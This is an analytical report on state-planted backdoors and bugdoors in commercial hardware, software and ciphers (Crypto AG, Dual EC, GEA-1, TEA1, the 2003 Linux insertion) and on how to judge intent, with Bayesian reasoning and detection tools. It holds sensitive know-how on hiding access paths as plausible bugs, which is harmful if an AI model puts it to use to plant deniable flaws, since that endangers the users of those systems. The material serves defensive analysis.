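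The Salt Typhoon intruders got into badly maintained carrier networks and found wiretap records there. They do not seem to have entered through the wiretap systems, and there is no public evidence that they used those systems to start new wiretaps, as the intruders in Athens did. Critics often cite the case as proof that access built for the police will let in spies, but the findings support the narrower claim that wiretap systems create a list of surveillance targets that intruders can steal. A carrier without such systems would still have lost its call records.

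### Can an agency keep an access path to itself?

The "nobody but us" (NOBUS) judgement held up in some of these cases. Nobody has publicly calculated the secret number d for the NSA's own Q in Dual EC, although the attack has been common knowledge since 2007. The strongest technical argument for a backdoor that needs a key is that rivals can't use it just by discovering it, as they could an ordinary flaw. The XZ backdoor also needed a key. Interdiction limits the danger differently, by weakening only the altered devices.

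Agencies also argue that the intelligence is worth the risk. During the 1979–81 hostage crisis, President Carter regularly asked how Iran was reacting to American messages. Then-NSA director Bobby Ray Inman told the Washington Post that the agency could answer about 85% of the time, because Iran and its go-between, Algeria, both used Crypto AG machines. He said he had no qualms. A former senior NSA official told Reuters in 2020 that agencies still seek special access because they consider it too valuable to give up (Claims Journal).

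Crypto AG is the best case for the "nobody but us" view, that a state can build in a weakness only it can exploit. The operation produced intelligence for decades, and there is no public evidence that an adversary of the United States learned to read messages from the rigged machines. But the CIA's historians thought as many as five or six countries might have been reading the traffic, and several European services had heard about the arrangement or worked it out. In practice, "us" was a small group of friendly agencies. The customers also included American allies such as Italy, Greece and Turkey, whose secrets were exposed to anyone else who found the weakness.

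The Juniper case is the best evidence against the idea that a state can keep a backdoor to itself. The mathematics of Dual EC protected the secret number that opened the backdoor, but it didn't stop an intruder from replacing the matching public value with one of their own. The victims could have included the US military, which used Juniper's firewalls and had reportedly insisted on the algorithm. Reuters reported that Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that a foreign government had converted the mechanism the NSA created.

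Dual EC did not let the intruder into Juniper's systems, but it made the break-in more damaging and harder to find. Juniper objected in its letter to Wyden that Dual EC neither caused nor aided the intrusion. The objection is fair in that someone who can rewrite a company's source code can add any backdoor, and adding the hidden master password took no help from the NSA. But a login with that password left a trace, even if a skilled intruder could delete it. By changing Q, the intruder could read traffic silently, and no test of the generator's output could reveal the change. Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding such a capability to a product without one would take far more extensive changes, which reviewers would be more likely to notice.

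Agencies have also lost control of flaws they found and kept secret. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools. About a month later, hackers whom the United States and Britain linked to North Korea used one of the tools in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

NOBUS therefore seems a reasonable bet for an implant in one target's router, which nobody else is likely to own or examine, but not for a weakness in a product that many organisations use for years, especially if the agency's own government is a customer. The NSA seems to have accepted part of this argument. Three former intelligence officials told Reuters that, since the Snowden leaks, the agency has had to weigh the possible fallout before seeking a backdoor and arrange for some warning if an adversary finds and exploits it. Outsiders cannot tell how well these rules work. The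 NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report on the Juniper case, but later said it could not find it.

### How common are these operations?

These cases are a poor guide to how often states get into commercial systems, because people can only count the operations that failed to stay secret. Several came to light by luck. The XZ backdoor might have lasted much longer if it had been half a second faster, as might the Athens intrusion if the intruders had tested their update properly. The memos about Dual EC and the article on interdiction became public because one contractor copied them. The real number of operations is almost certainly higher than the known number. Former Western intelligence officials told the Washington Post that the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company and propped up a third, neither of which they named.

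Nobody can say how much higher. To work out a rate, we would also need to know how many products agencies tried and failed to compromise, and how many they never tried to compromise. Products without hidden access paths do not make the news, and usually nobody can prove that a product has none. The disputed cases, such as the allegations about Supermicro and Huawei, do not help with the count because the facts are uncertain.

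The list is also a bad basis for comparing countries. Most of what the public knows about American operations comes from leaked American documents. Information about Russian and Chinese operations comes mostly from victims and Western governments, which can report only the intrusions that someone detected. No comparable set of documents has leaked from Russia or China, so the list would largely miss any supplier or standards operations those countries have run.

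Known cases undercount recent operations because some take decades to become public. The SolarWinds break-in came to light within two years and the Juniper one within about three, but the details of Crypto AG's ownership took half a century to emerge. If an agency secretly bought a supplier of data-centre equipment in 2015, the public probably does not know yet.

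## How can a deliberate access path be told from a mistake?

Investigators of Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG eventually had leaked documents. Someone who finds a flaw in a server's firmware usually has no such documents and must work out from the code and its origins whether anybody put the flaw there on purpose.

### What the code can show

Thomas and Francillon, who break a backdoor into an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state, model a computer system as a finite state machine. This is a list of the states the system can be in, such as "logged out" or "administrator", and the conditions for moving between them. They compare four versions of the system:

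- what the developer intended
- what the developer actually built
- what the user expects
- what an analyst recovers by taking the finished product apart

By their definition, the developer intended at least part of a backdoor, and that part is present in the real system, but the user doesn't expect it. An accidental flaw is also present in the real system, but neither the developer nor the user expected it. An analyst can examine the real system but has to infer what the developer intended.

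A hard-coded password, like the one in a backdoored router, is easy to recognize as deliberate. Thomas and Francillon call the step from trigger to payload in such a backdoor explicit, because it is written into the program, where an analyst can find it. They class every backdoor of this kind as intentional, since somebody had to write the code that checks for the password.

It is much harder to tell whether a buffer overflow is deliberate. Suppose a program sets aside 80 bytes of memory for a username and password, then copies in whatever the user typed without checking its length. A longer entry overwrites the neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully can make the program jump to other code and skip the login. No line of the program grants this access. Programmers have made the same error by accident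 for decades, and the program would be identical if one had left out the length check on purpose.

Thomas and Francillon therefore use three classes:

| Class | How the trigger leads to the payload | Did the developer intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoor | Through a step written into the program | Yes |
| Deniable backdoor | Through what looks like a bug | Non-technical evidence suggests so, without proving it |
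| Accidental vulnerability | Through a bug | No evidence that anyone did |

No technical test separates a deniable backdoor from an accidental vulnerability, because the code can be the same in both cases.

Some backdoors combine a plausible bug with a part that is hard to explain as a mistake. In one of Thomas and Francillon's examples, the username "bugdoor" leads to a password check with a buffer overflow, while every other username leads to a safe one. The overflow could be a slip, but it is hard to think of an honest reason for sending one username to the unsafe check. They also discuss an experimental backdoor in the Nginx web server. Its trigger could pass for a careless mistake, the use of variables that the program had never set. But its payload was a chain of hidden instructions that the processor would reach only by starting to read in the middle of other instructions, so anyone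 who found it could argue that it was deliberate.

Thomas and Francillon also classified eleven real backdoors, in products such as routers and security cameras, and found that none was deniable. This is probably because someone who finds a well-disguised backdoor is likely to report it as an ordinary vulnerability, which keeps it off lists of known backdoors.

Even when a backdoor is clearly deliberate, the code may not show why someone added it. In *Static Detection of Application Backdoors*, Wysopal and Eng describe Borland's InterBase database, which accepted the username "politically" with the password "correct". Nobody outside the company noticed for seven years, until the source code became public. Someone must have added this login deliberately, but the code doesn't show whether it was for spying or convenience. Wysopal and Eng note that appliance makers often create hidden accounts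 for customer support. A backdoor can also be partly accidental, as when a programmer deliberately adds a debugging account and the company forgets to remove it.

The company selling a product may not have written the backdoor in it. *Backdoor Detection Systems for Embedded Devices* (Thomas, 2018) traces a backdoor in Cisco, Netgear and Linksys routers to shared code from SerComm, a Taiwanese manufacturer.

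### Evidence from outside the code

Analysts can also look at how a flaw got into a product and what happened afterwards.

| Evidence | What would suggest intent | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Change history | The flaw arrived outside the normal approval process | Developers in a hurry skip approval too |
| Authorship | The author is untraceable, or the named author denies the change | Honest contributors use pseudonyms, and a spy can use a trusted developer's account |
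| Purpose | The change does nothing useful except open access | Unfinished or abandoned code can look pointless |
| Improbability | A random error would almost never produce this weakness | Analysts remember odd coincidences and forget flaws without any |
| Need for a secret | Only someone with a particular key can exploit it | Companies also build keyed access for repairs |
| Vendor's response | The vendor explains the flaw falsely, or quietly restores it | Many vendors are slow and defensive about ordinary flaws |
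| Use | An agency exploited it before anyone else knew of it | Agencies also find accidental flaws, or buy them |

The need for a secret is probably the strongest of these signs, because a mistake hardly ever produces an access path that only the holder of a particular key can use. The XZ Utils backdoor required such a key, which is one reason nobody mistook it for an error. An intelligence agency's use of a flaw is weaker evidence of intent than it seems. WannaCry relied on a leaked NSA tool, but the Windows flaw it exploited was, as far as anyone knows, an ordinary mistake by Microsoft.

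How much of this evidence an outsider can get depends on the product. Participants in a government security meeting, described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), observed that buyers of proprietary software have to trust the vendor, whereas with open-source software they can look to the code and the process that produced it. For closed products, Thomas and Francillon suggest comparing successive versions to find when a flaw first appeared, then asking whether there was a legitimate reason for the change. This helps, but it doesn't show who made or approved the change. An outsider could therefore trace an error in Linux to a named account, but might never learn whether the same error in a server's BMC was deliberate.

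### The Linux insertion of 2003

On 4 November 2003 someone tried to plant two lines of code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux's developers kept the master copy in a system called BitKeeper. Because some of them disliked BitKeeper, a program also produced a second copy in an older system, CVS. The person who tried to plant the lines edited the CVS copy directly.

The new lines changed wait4, a function that lets a program wait for another to finish. They appeared to return an error if a program run by root, the administrator account with full control of the system, called wait4 with an odd combination of options. Root has user ID 0. In the C programming language, `uid == 0` tests whether the user ID is 0, but `uid = 0` sets it to 0. The intruder had written a single equals sign, so any program that called wait4 with those options would become root. C also treats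 the result of that assignment as false, so the check would never return an error.

The change history was the most damaging evidence. McVoy (2003), who ran the company behind BitKeeper, reported in *BK2CVS problem* that the edit lacked the pointer to a BitKeeper change that genuine entries carried. McVoy also confirmed that the lines were not in the master copy. A program generated the CVS copy, so nobody had a normal reason to edit it by hand.

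**Authorship.** The log listed the change's author as "davem", the username of kernel developer David Miller, who denied making it. Linux Today's *Linux Kernel 'Back Door' Attempt* treats the attribution as false. About 20 minutes after the insertion, somebody using the same name deleted 58 lines, restored them two minutes later, and left a message saying they had worked on the wrong file. This may have been an attempt to make the edits look like an innocent mistake.

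**Purpose.** InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) points out that wait4 should have nothing to do with the user ID. Stronger evidence against an innocent mistake came from a programmer on the Linux mailing list, who noticed that the new check would have done nothing even with the correct double equals sign, because the next line of the function overwrote the error code.

**Improbability.** Typing one equals sign instead of two is one of the most common slips in C, so it made a good disguise. The brackets around `uid = 0` are weak evidence of intent. Another programmer on the list thought they were there to prevent a compiler warning, but a reader commenting on Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) replied to a similar argument that the line would not compile without them, and that many programmers add such brackets to an ordinary comparison anyway.

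Anyone who had read the code and could run a program on the machine could have become root without knowing a secret. This is slight evidence that a careful intelligence agency was not responsible, but it is not evidence that the code was a mistake.

McVoy's company found the difference in its nightly comparison of the copies and removed the lines within 24 hours. Nobody is known to have used them. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, said the lines could not have reached an official release, but McVoy thought a developer working from the CVS copy could have unknowingly submitted them in a larger patch.

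Freedom to Tinker concludes that this was definitely an attempt to insert a backdoor, by someone who will probably never be identified. A commenter suggested that an exhausted developer with server access might have skipped the approval process, but another replied that such a person would have admitted it by then. The reply is convincing, especially since the check would have had no purpose even if written correctly.

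Participants at an industry meeting said that people can infer the intent of a code change only from its outcomes (*S3C2 Summit 2025-03*, 2025). The 2003 case is a counterexample, because the change had no outcome, yet its history makes the intent fairly clear. The evidence would have been much thinner if the lines had reached Torvalds by email, in a large patch that seemed to come from a trusted developer. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, warned at the time that someone could forge such an email.

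### How much should one clue count?

Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that somebody planted 1 flaw in every 1,000, and that a suspicious feature appears in 50% of planted flaws but only 0.1% of accidental ones. Among a million flaws:

- 1,000 are planted, of which 500 have the feature.
- 999,000 are accidental, of which 999 have the feature.

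Of the 1,499 flaws with the feature, 500 are planted, or about 33%. The clue has raised the probability of intent from 0.1% to about one third. In terms of odds, the calculation is:

(1 ÷ 999) × (50% ÷ 0.1%) ≈ 0.5

Odds of 0.5, or one to two, are the same as a probability of one third. The clue multiplies the odds by 500 whatever the starting point, so the answer depends heavily on the prior, the share of planted flaws assumed before seeing the clue:

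| Share of flaws that are planted | Probability of intent after finding the feature |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 98% |

Two analysts can therefore agree about every technical detail and still disagree about whether a flaw was deliberate. Nobody has a good estimate of the prior probability that a flaw was planted. Wysopal and Eng cite a 2007 study that found unwanted code, such as backdoors, in 23 of 100 randomly chosen software packages. But that is a share of packages, not of flaws, and "unwanted code" includes more than backdoors. GitHub's figure of 17% comes mostly from malicious packages on npm. The planted share of the flaws that researchers find in established products is probably far smaller than either number.

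The assumption that only 0.1% of accidental flaws have the feature is just as questionable, because an analyst who studies one flaw for weeks will usually find something odd about it. The fair figure to use is the share of accidental flaws with any feature that would look equally suspicious. If that share is 5%, the clue raises the probability that the flaw is deliberate from 0.1% to only about 1%.

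Further clues can make a strong case if they are independent. A second clue that is 20 times as common in planted flaws as in accidental ones would raise the probability that the flaw was planted from one-third to about 91%. But a slow fix and an evasive statement might both come from the same badly run security team, and treating them as independent would overstate that probability.

The feature's absence is only weak evidence that a flaw was a mistake. Half of the planted flaws in the example lack the feature, so not finding it lowers the probability that the flaw was planted from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

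### Why an agency might choose a bugdoor

A skilled agency can avoid leaving most of these clues. It can have a programmer join a project under a plausible identity, do useful work, and submit a change that has a real purpose but contains a small error. Aitel (2024), in *Bugdoor vs Backdoor*, knows of no serious hacking group that hasn't experimented with this. The new code might handle some input badly or get a login check slightly wrong in rare circumstances. The change may not even need to contain an error, because it can instead expose an old flaw that was previously unreachable.

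The main advantage of a bugdoor is that when someone finds it, the vendor issues a patch, the programmer apologises, and nobody investigates a foreign government. For the same reason, the owners of Crypto AG wanted rigged algorithms whose flaws could pass for human error.

Leaving a known flaw in place is even easier to deny. New America's *Not Every Huawei Flaw Is a Backdoor* (2019) uses "bugdoor" only in this sense, for a flaw that arose naturally and somebody chose to keep for use. The change history contains nothing suspicious, because the original mistake was honest. The evidence would be inside the company, for example in a bug report that a manager closed without a good reason. New America considers it nearly impossible to distinguish a bugdoor from a common vulnerability without good human sources.

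Aitel objects that bugdoors give up exclusive control. Other hackers can find the flaw, and so can fuzzers, programs that feed software varied inputs to see what breaks. Anyone who can write an exploit can then use it. Exploits that corrupt memory also sometimes fail, which can crash the target and alert its owner, and the unusual traffic they need may reveal them. Aitel concludes that "Bugdoors are never a NOBUS capability." The XZ backdoor was much closer to one because it required a private key and tied each signed command to the target server's own key, so someone who recorded a command could not reuse it against another server.

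Aitel's "never" is too strong for cryptography, where a weakness can look like a design error and still be useless to anyone without intercepted messages and enormous computing power. Dual_EC_DRBG had a secret key, but for a while at least its sponsors could defend the design as an ordinary choice. But Aitel's argument seems right for the memory errors common in firmware and drivers, because there an agency has to choose between a lock that keeps others out, which would reveal its intent, and a plain bug, which its rivals could use.

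Automated bug-finding is making that choice harder. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a scan of 14 software projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL, that produced 2,933 distinct findings. The system examined 2,125 of them further and confirmed 644 by running the code and observing a crash or similar effect. Such a tool can find a flaw whether or not someone planted it. As these scans become easier to run, others will probably discover a bugdoor in a popular library sooner.

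### Can automated tools recognise a planted flaw?

Ordinary fuzzers look mostly for crashes, which a well-made backdoor does not cause. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for inputs that should have similar effects but do not. For example, if most wrong passwords make a login program print an error message but one makes it start a command session, the tool raises an alarm. ROSA found all 17 backdoors in its test set, seven of them real, in an average of an hour and a half. A person had to check about seven suspicious behaviours per run.

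A later tool, LILY, described in *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026), checks each change before a project accepts it. It raises an alarm only when a program does something that is both new since the last version and unusual for the current one. In ten-minute tests, it caught backdoored changes 90% of the time and raised false alarms in 0.2% of tests on safe ones. Three of the 13 test backdoors were real. Detection fell to 54% when an attacker had slipped examples of the backdoor's trigger into LILY's stock of normal inputs. A stricter mode defeated this trick but raised more false alarms.

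LILY and ROSA do not use language models. Even with a very good false-alarm rate of 0.2%, only about 31% of LILY's alarms would be real if 1 change in 1,000 contained a backdoor. If one in a million did, about 1 alarm in 2,200 would be real.

Language models can help when the source code is unavailable. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) had models describe what changed between two versions of a compiled program, score how sensitive each changed function was, and judge whether the update was malicious. The best setup caught 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of the updates it flagged were malicious. It also gave high scores to the functions that carried the XZ backdoor. But three quarters of the test updates were malicious, a far higher share than in practice, and the planted code was blatant, including ransomware.

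Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, gave AI agents compiled programs and tools to reverse-engineer them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks, and models wrongly reported a problem in 28% of the tests on clean programs. In one task, Claude found the backdoor, which ran commands sent over the network, but decided it was probably a normal feature without checking where the commands came from.

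Results have improved since. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists an OpenAI model that detected 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, too few to establish the false-alarm rate of under 0.001% that Grabowski and colleagues want for practical use. The newest models listed date from about spring 2026, and much stronger ones have come out since, so these scores don't show the limit of what AI can do now.

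None of these tests required a tool to distinguish a planted buffer overflow from an honest one. Most of the backdoors in them belong to Thomas and Francillon's intentional class, in which the program contains code for the secret function. A fuzzer that hit a bugdoor would probably report an ordinary crash. Kokkonis and colleagues mention a system from other researchers that looks for odd behaviour by contributors instead of odd code. It caught 15 of 19 attacks, with false alarms on about 11% of harmless changes. That false-alarm rate is too high to block changes automatically, but the approach is closer to what an investigation into intent needs.

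### Does intent matter to the defender?

An attacker can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one, so an operator should fix a serious flaw at once, without waiting to find out how it got there.

How an operator should respond to a flaw depends heavily on whether it was deliberate. The operator can deal with an honest mistake by installing the patch and looking for similar errors. If the flaw was planted, the operator also has to suspect everything else the same person or company supplied, including the patch, and may need to replace keys and rebuild its servers from software it trusts.

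New America distinguishes between suppliers that enable a state's spying by providing backdoors, those that are complicit because they leave bugdoors open, and those that are merely apathetic about security. It suggests that a blanket ban is probably right for enabling or complicit suppliers until their behaviour clearly changes. An apathetic supplier might be acceptable for less sensitive parts of a network. This is sensible, but it may be too lenient on apathetic suppliers, because one that keeps shipping serious flaws gives intelligence agencies many ways in without cooperating with them.

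It also matters who intended the backdoor. SolarWinds shipped one that intruders had deliberately planted, so the company was a victim. A customer deciding whether to stay with SolarWinds would want to know how well it had since secured its build process, but better security would not have made Crypto AG trustworthy.

An AI developer needs less proof to change suppliers than to make a public accusation. At the one-third probability in the worked example, an accusation would be wrong two times out of three, but the developer might still reasonably change suppliers if it could buy an equally good part elsewhere at a similar price.

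## What did the evidence show in disputed cases?

The evidence of intent varies widely across several well-known disputed cases. The standards body behind two weak ciphers eventually confirmed that it had deliberately limited their strength. Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had put spy chips on server boards, but nobody has ever shown one of those boards in public.

### GEA-1, a weakness too unlikely to be chance

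In the early 2000s, many phones connected to the internet through a service called GPRS. Its first cipher, GEA-1, encrypted data between the phone and the network. Experts working for ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, designed it in 1998 and kept the design secret. GEA-1 has a 64-bit key, so an attacker should have to try up to 2⁶⁴ keys to find the right one.

Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, obtained the design from an anonymous source and found an attack that takes about 2⁴⁰ steps, roughly 17 million times less work. GEA-1 turns the key into a 64-bit seed and uses the seed to fill three registers, A, B and C, which hold 31, 32 and 33 bits. The attack exploits a relationship between two of them:

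1. A and C hold 64 bits between them, so they should have close to 2⁶⁴ possible starting states. But 24 bits' worth of the seed affects neither register, which leaves only 2⁴⁰.
2. The attacker calculates in advance what B would output from each of its 2³² starting states, and stores the results in a table.
3. The attacker records some encrypted traffic and guesses 65 bits of the original data, which is realistic because internet traffic begins with predictable headers. Comparing the guess with the encrypted version reveals 65 bits of the cipher's output.
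4. For each of the 2⁴⁰ states of A and C, the attacker subtracts their contribution from that output and looks up the remainder in the table. A match reveals the seed, and the key follows from it.

Once the table was ready, the attack took 25 minutes on four server processors.

To test whether this could be an accident, Beierle and colleagues generated a million random pairs of registers with the same lengths as A and C. The overlap was below 5 bits in 998,027 of them. The largest was 9 bits, which occurred five times, compared with 24 in GEA-1. Each extra bit of overlap in their sample was about four times rarer than the one before. If that pattern continued, a random design would have an overlap of 24 bits about once in 200 trillion tries. This extrapolation is crude, but even if it were wrong by a factor of a million, chance would still be a poor explanation.

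The experiment excludes only a random choice. An honest designer might have followed some rule that produced the overlap unintentionally, so the documents matter too. ETSI's *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage* (1998) lists among the design criteria that the algorithm should be generally exportable, and that its strength should be the best possible within that limit. French decrees of the same year relaxed the rules for ciphers that an attacker could break in 2⁴⁰ trials, exactly GEA-1's real strength. (They also had a separate exemption for ordinary mobile phones, so the match is suggestive rather than conclusive.)

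ETSI then settled the matter when a spokesperson said it had followed export regulations "that limited the strength of GEA-1", according to Vice's *Bombshell Report Finds Phone Network Encryption Was Deliberately Weakened*. ETSI also said the rules had eased by the time it introduced the successor, GEA-2. Beierle and colleagues also broke GEA-2, but the method was much harder and they found no similar overlap in it.

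The weakness remained in phones long after the reason for it had gone. ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but Beierle and colleagues tested six phones released between 2016 and 2018 and found that all of them still supported it. An attacker with a fake base station could make such a phone reuse an old key with GEA-1, recover the key, and decrypt earlier traffic that a stronger cipher had protected. In January 2021, the phone industry added a certification test to check that phones do not support GEA-1.

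### TEA1, where the argument is about the word "backdoor"

Police forces, railways and power companies around the world use the TETRA radio standard, whose ciphers ETSI also kept secret. In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) recovered three of the four ciphers from firmware for a Motorola radio, after breaking into the protected part of the processor that concealed them.

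The ciphers TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3 all accept an 80-bit key. TEA2 and TEA3 load the whole key into the register that drives the encryption, but TEA1 first compresses it to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, and one graphics card tried them all in 52 seconds. The compression step is written into the cipher, so no statistical experiment was needed to show the weakness. Meijer and colleagues call the weakening obviously deliberate. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had independently found the same thing but did not plan to publish it.

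ETSI does not deny limiting the cipher's strength. ETSI (2023) said that it had specified TETRA's security together with national security agencies, that export regulations determined the strength of the encryption, and that this was not a backdoor. In Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI group responsible for TETRA, said that a cipher with 80 bits of real strength would not have been exportable and that government authorities had given some help with the design. A developer of TEA1 told Crypto Museum that the reduction was in ETSI's specification and clearly visible in the code.

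ETSI rejects the word "backdoor" on the grounds that the weakening was not covert. Wouter Bokslag replied, in Dark Reading's *TETRA Owner Dismiss Backdoor Claims in Vulnerability Research*, that as far as the researchers knew, nobody had ever advertised TEA1 as weaker than the other 80-bit ciphers in its family. Bokslag has the better argument, because manufacturers knew the real key strength only under a confidentiality agreement, and Murgatroyd accepted that it was not public. The weakening was deliberate and hidden from users, so TEA1 had a backdoor, and so did GEA-1.

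The export rules explain why TEA1 was weakened, but they do not make the motive innocent, because governments restricted exports of strong encryption largely so that their intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. Weakening TEA1 for export may therefore have meant weakening it for spies. Murgatroyd assumed that 32 bits had been enough protection 25 years earlier, but this is doubtful because the researchers also broke TEA1 on a laptop from 1998, according to Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023).

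ETSI released replacement ciphers in 2022 and decided to publish its algorithms after the researchers had published the old ones. But one of the replacements, TEA7, is also obviously weakened, according to *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* (2025). ETSI had advised TEA1's users to add end-to-end encryption. In 2025 the same Dutch researchers found that at least one such product, of a type ETSI had endorsed, cuts its 128-bit key to 56 bits before encrypting (Schneier, *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, 2025). Finding a 56-bit key takes about 17 million times as much work as finding a 32-bit one, but a well-funded agency can do it.

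TEA3 shows why an oddity in a cipher should not automatically be read as deliberate. Its substitution table should turn each input into a different output, but two inputs give the same output and one output never appears. A cryptographer told Zetter that this "absolutely reeks" of a deliberate backdoor and expected someone to publish an attack within about a year. Gregor Leander, one of the researchers who had broken GEA-1, thought the table very poor but could not find a way to exploit it. Meijer and colleagues noticed that the duplicate and missing values differ by a single bit, which could result from a copying error. The 2025 analysis of TEA3 found another feature that looks suspicious at first glance, a key register that splits into two 40-bit halves. Nobody is known to have turned either oddity into a practical attack.

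### The Apple registers in Operation Triangulation

In 2023 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that somebody had hacked its employees' iPhones. The attack, which it named Operation Triangulation, began with an iMessage attachment that the phone processed without showing the user anything. The attack combined four flaws that Apple did not know about. The dispute is over whether Apple, or someone at Apple, had left a way in for the attackers.

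The suspicion comes from one of the four flaws. Recent iPhones have a hardware protection that stops even an intruder who has taken over the operating system from altering the most sensitive parts of memory. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), of Kaspersky, found that the attackers bypassed this protection by writing to undocumented hardware registers, which are small storage locations that control parts of a chip. If an attacker wrote the data, its destination and a short check value to these registers in the right order, the chip would put the data in protected memory.

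Larin searched Apple's firmware and public source code for any mention of the registers and found none. He also monitored a Mac whose chip had the same feature, and macOS never used it. Larin and colleagues guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory had used it for debugging or testing, or that Apple had included it by mistake. They could not explain how the attackers had learned about it.

The check value was the most suspicious detail because it looked like a secret password. In January 2024 the hardware hacker Hector Martin worked out that it was an error-correcting code, which lets a memory chip detect and repair corrupted bits. This makes a test feature more likely, because engineers who write directly to memory to test it have to supply the correction bits themselves, and someone designing a secret lock would be unlikely to choose a code meant for repairing errors.

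It also makes the attackers' knowledge a little easier to explain. The code combines 10-bit numbers from a 256-entry table, one for each data bit that is set. Someone who could tell whether a guess was right could work out each entry separately in at most 1,024 tries, or about 262,000 for the whole table. The attackers could not have learned from this that the registers existed or in what order to use them. They might have learned that from long experimentation, a leaked document, an accidental source code release or an insider.

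Russia's security service accused Apple of working with the NSA, and Apple denied ever having built a backdoor for any government. BGR's *Most Sophisticated iPhone Attack Ever Used A Hidden Hardware Feature* notes that the Russian officials offered no evidence, and Kaspersky could not attribute the attack to any known group. The hidden feature seems best explained as one left over from testing and forgotten. The attack also exploited an undocumented font instruction from the early 1990s, long before the iPhone, so the attackers were evidently good at finding old, unused features.

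Apple blocked access to the registers in a 2023 update, but other attackers have since used the flaw on phones without that update. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, and The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026) lists the register flaw among them. According to Kaspersky, a surveillance company's customer used the kit first, followed by attackers in Ukraine and by others in China who were after money. These later attacks don't show who first knew about the registers, because Kaspersky had published the details in 2023.

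A similar dispute in 2025 ended faster. Tarlogic, a Spanish security company, found 29 undocumented commands in the ESP32, a cheap wireless chip used in many devices, and announced that they were a backdoor. The manufacturer said the commands were for debugging, and critics pointed out that normally only someone who already controlled the device's software could use them. Tarlogic then began calling the commands a hidden feature instead of a backdoor.

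### The Contec patient monitor

In January 2025, CISA warned that the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made hospital monitor, contained a backdoor. Its firmware could switch on the network connection, contact a fixed internet address and replace the monitor's programs with files from that address. The monitor also sent patients' data to the address, which belonged to a university with no apparent connection to Contec. Whoever controlled the address could have run any software on the monitor.

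CISA thought it very unlikely that this was just a crude way of installing updates, because the function did not check that the files were genuine or keep track of versions.

Claroty, which specialises in the security of medical and industrial equipment, examined the same firmware and concluded within days that the problem was most likely bad design. It found the address in the manual. Contec, and companies that resold the monitor under their own names, told hospitals to assign that address to the central computer that collects readings from the bedside monitors. If a hospital followed the instructions, the monitor would send its data to that computer; otherwise, the data could go out to the internet.

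The manual is good evidence against a covert operation, because a spy would have little reason to print the address in it. CISA's technical findings are consistent with Claroty's explanation, and the missing checks are what one would expect from careless developers. But the manual explains only the address, and a hospital that read it might not have expected the monitor to replace its own programs with whatever it found at that address. The developers also chose a public address belonging to a university, which is odd. They might have copied it from a test network, though nobody has confirmed this.

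No public evidence shows that anyone used the function against a hospital, and the US Food and Drug Administration said it knew of no related incidents or injuries. The case for deliberate spying therefore looks weak. The disagreement made little difference to hospitals, because under either explanation they should keep the monitor from reaching that address.

### Huawei and the count of potential backdoors

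Huawei has probably faced the longest outside inspection of any supplier. From 2010 it paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared British staff examined its source code. A board led by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversaw the work from 2014.

In its 2019 report, the board strongly criticized Huawei's engineering. One mobile base station product contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL in four versions, as well as more than 300 partial copies. Anyone fixing a flaw in OpenSSL would have to find and update all of them. But the board reported that the NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

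This is fairly strong evidence against crude backdoors in the code the centre read, but much weaker evidence about what Huawei's customers were running, because the evaluators had trouble confirming that the source code they inspected produced the software Huawei shipped. Bugdoors are also easier to hide in messy code, so the poor engineering that explained the flaws made it harder to rule out that one had been planted.

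In 2019, the American security company Finite State ran automated tests on nearly 10,000 firmware images for 558 Huawei products and reported that 55% of the images had at least one potential backdoor. These included hard-coded passwords and cryptographic keys that could let someone log in. Huawei objected that Finite State had not consulted it and had tested some outdated versions.

The 55% figure is a reason to worry about Huawei's security, but it says very little about intent. Three things would be needed to make it informative:

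- A count of separate flaws. There were about 18 images for each product, so a single forgotten account in shared code could appear in a great many of them.
- A check of each result. Some passwords may have been documented, or may have worked only from inside the customer's own network.
- The same count for other companies. If the test flagged 40% of the images from honest but careless manufacturers, a result of 55% would hardly change the odds that Huawei had acted deliberately.

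Finite State compared one Huawei switch with similar products from Juniper and Arista, and the Huawei switch did worse on most measures. The comparison was of quality and covered only three products. Finite State's *Vulnerability or Backdoor?* makes clear that the company does not treat its count as proof of intent.

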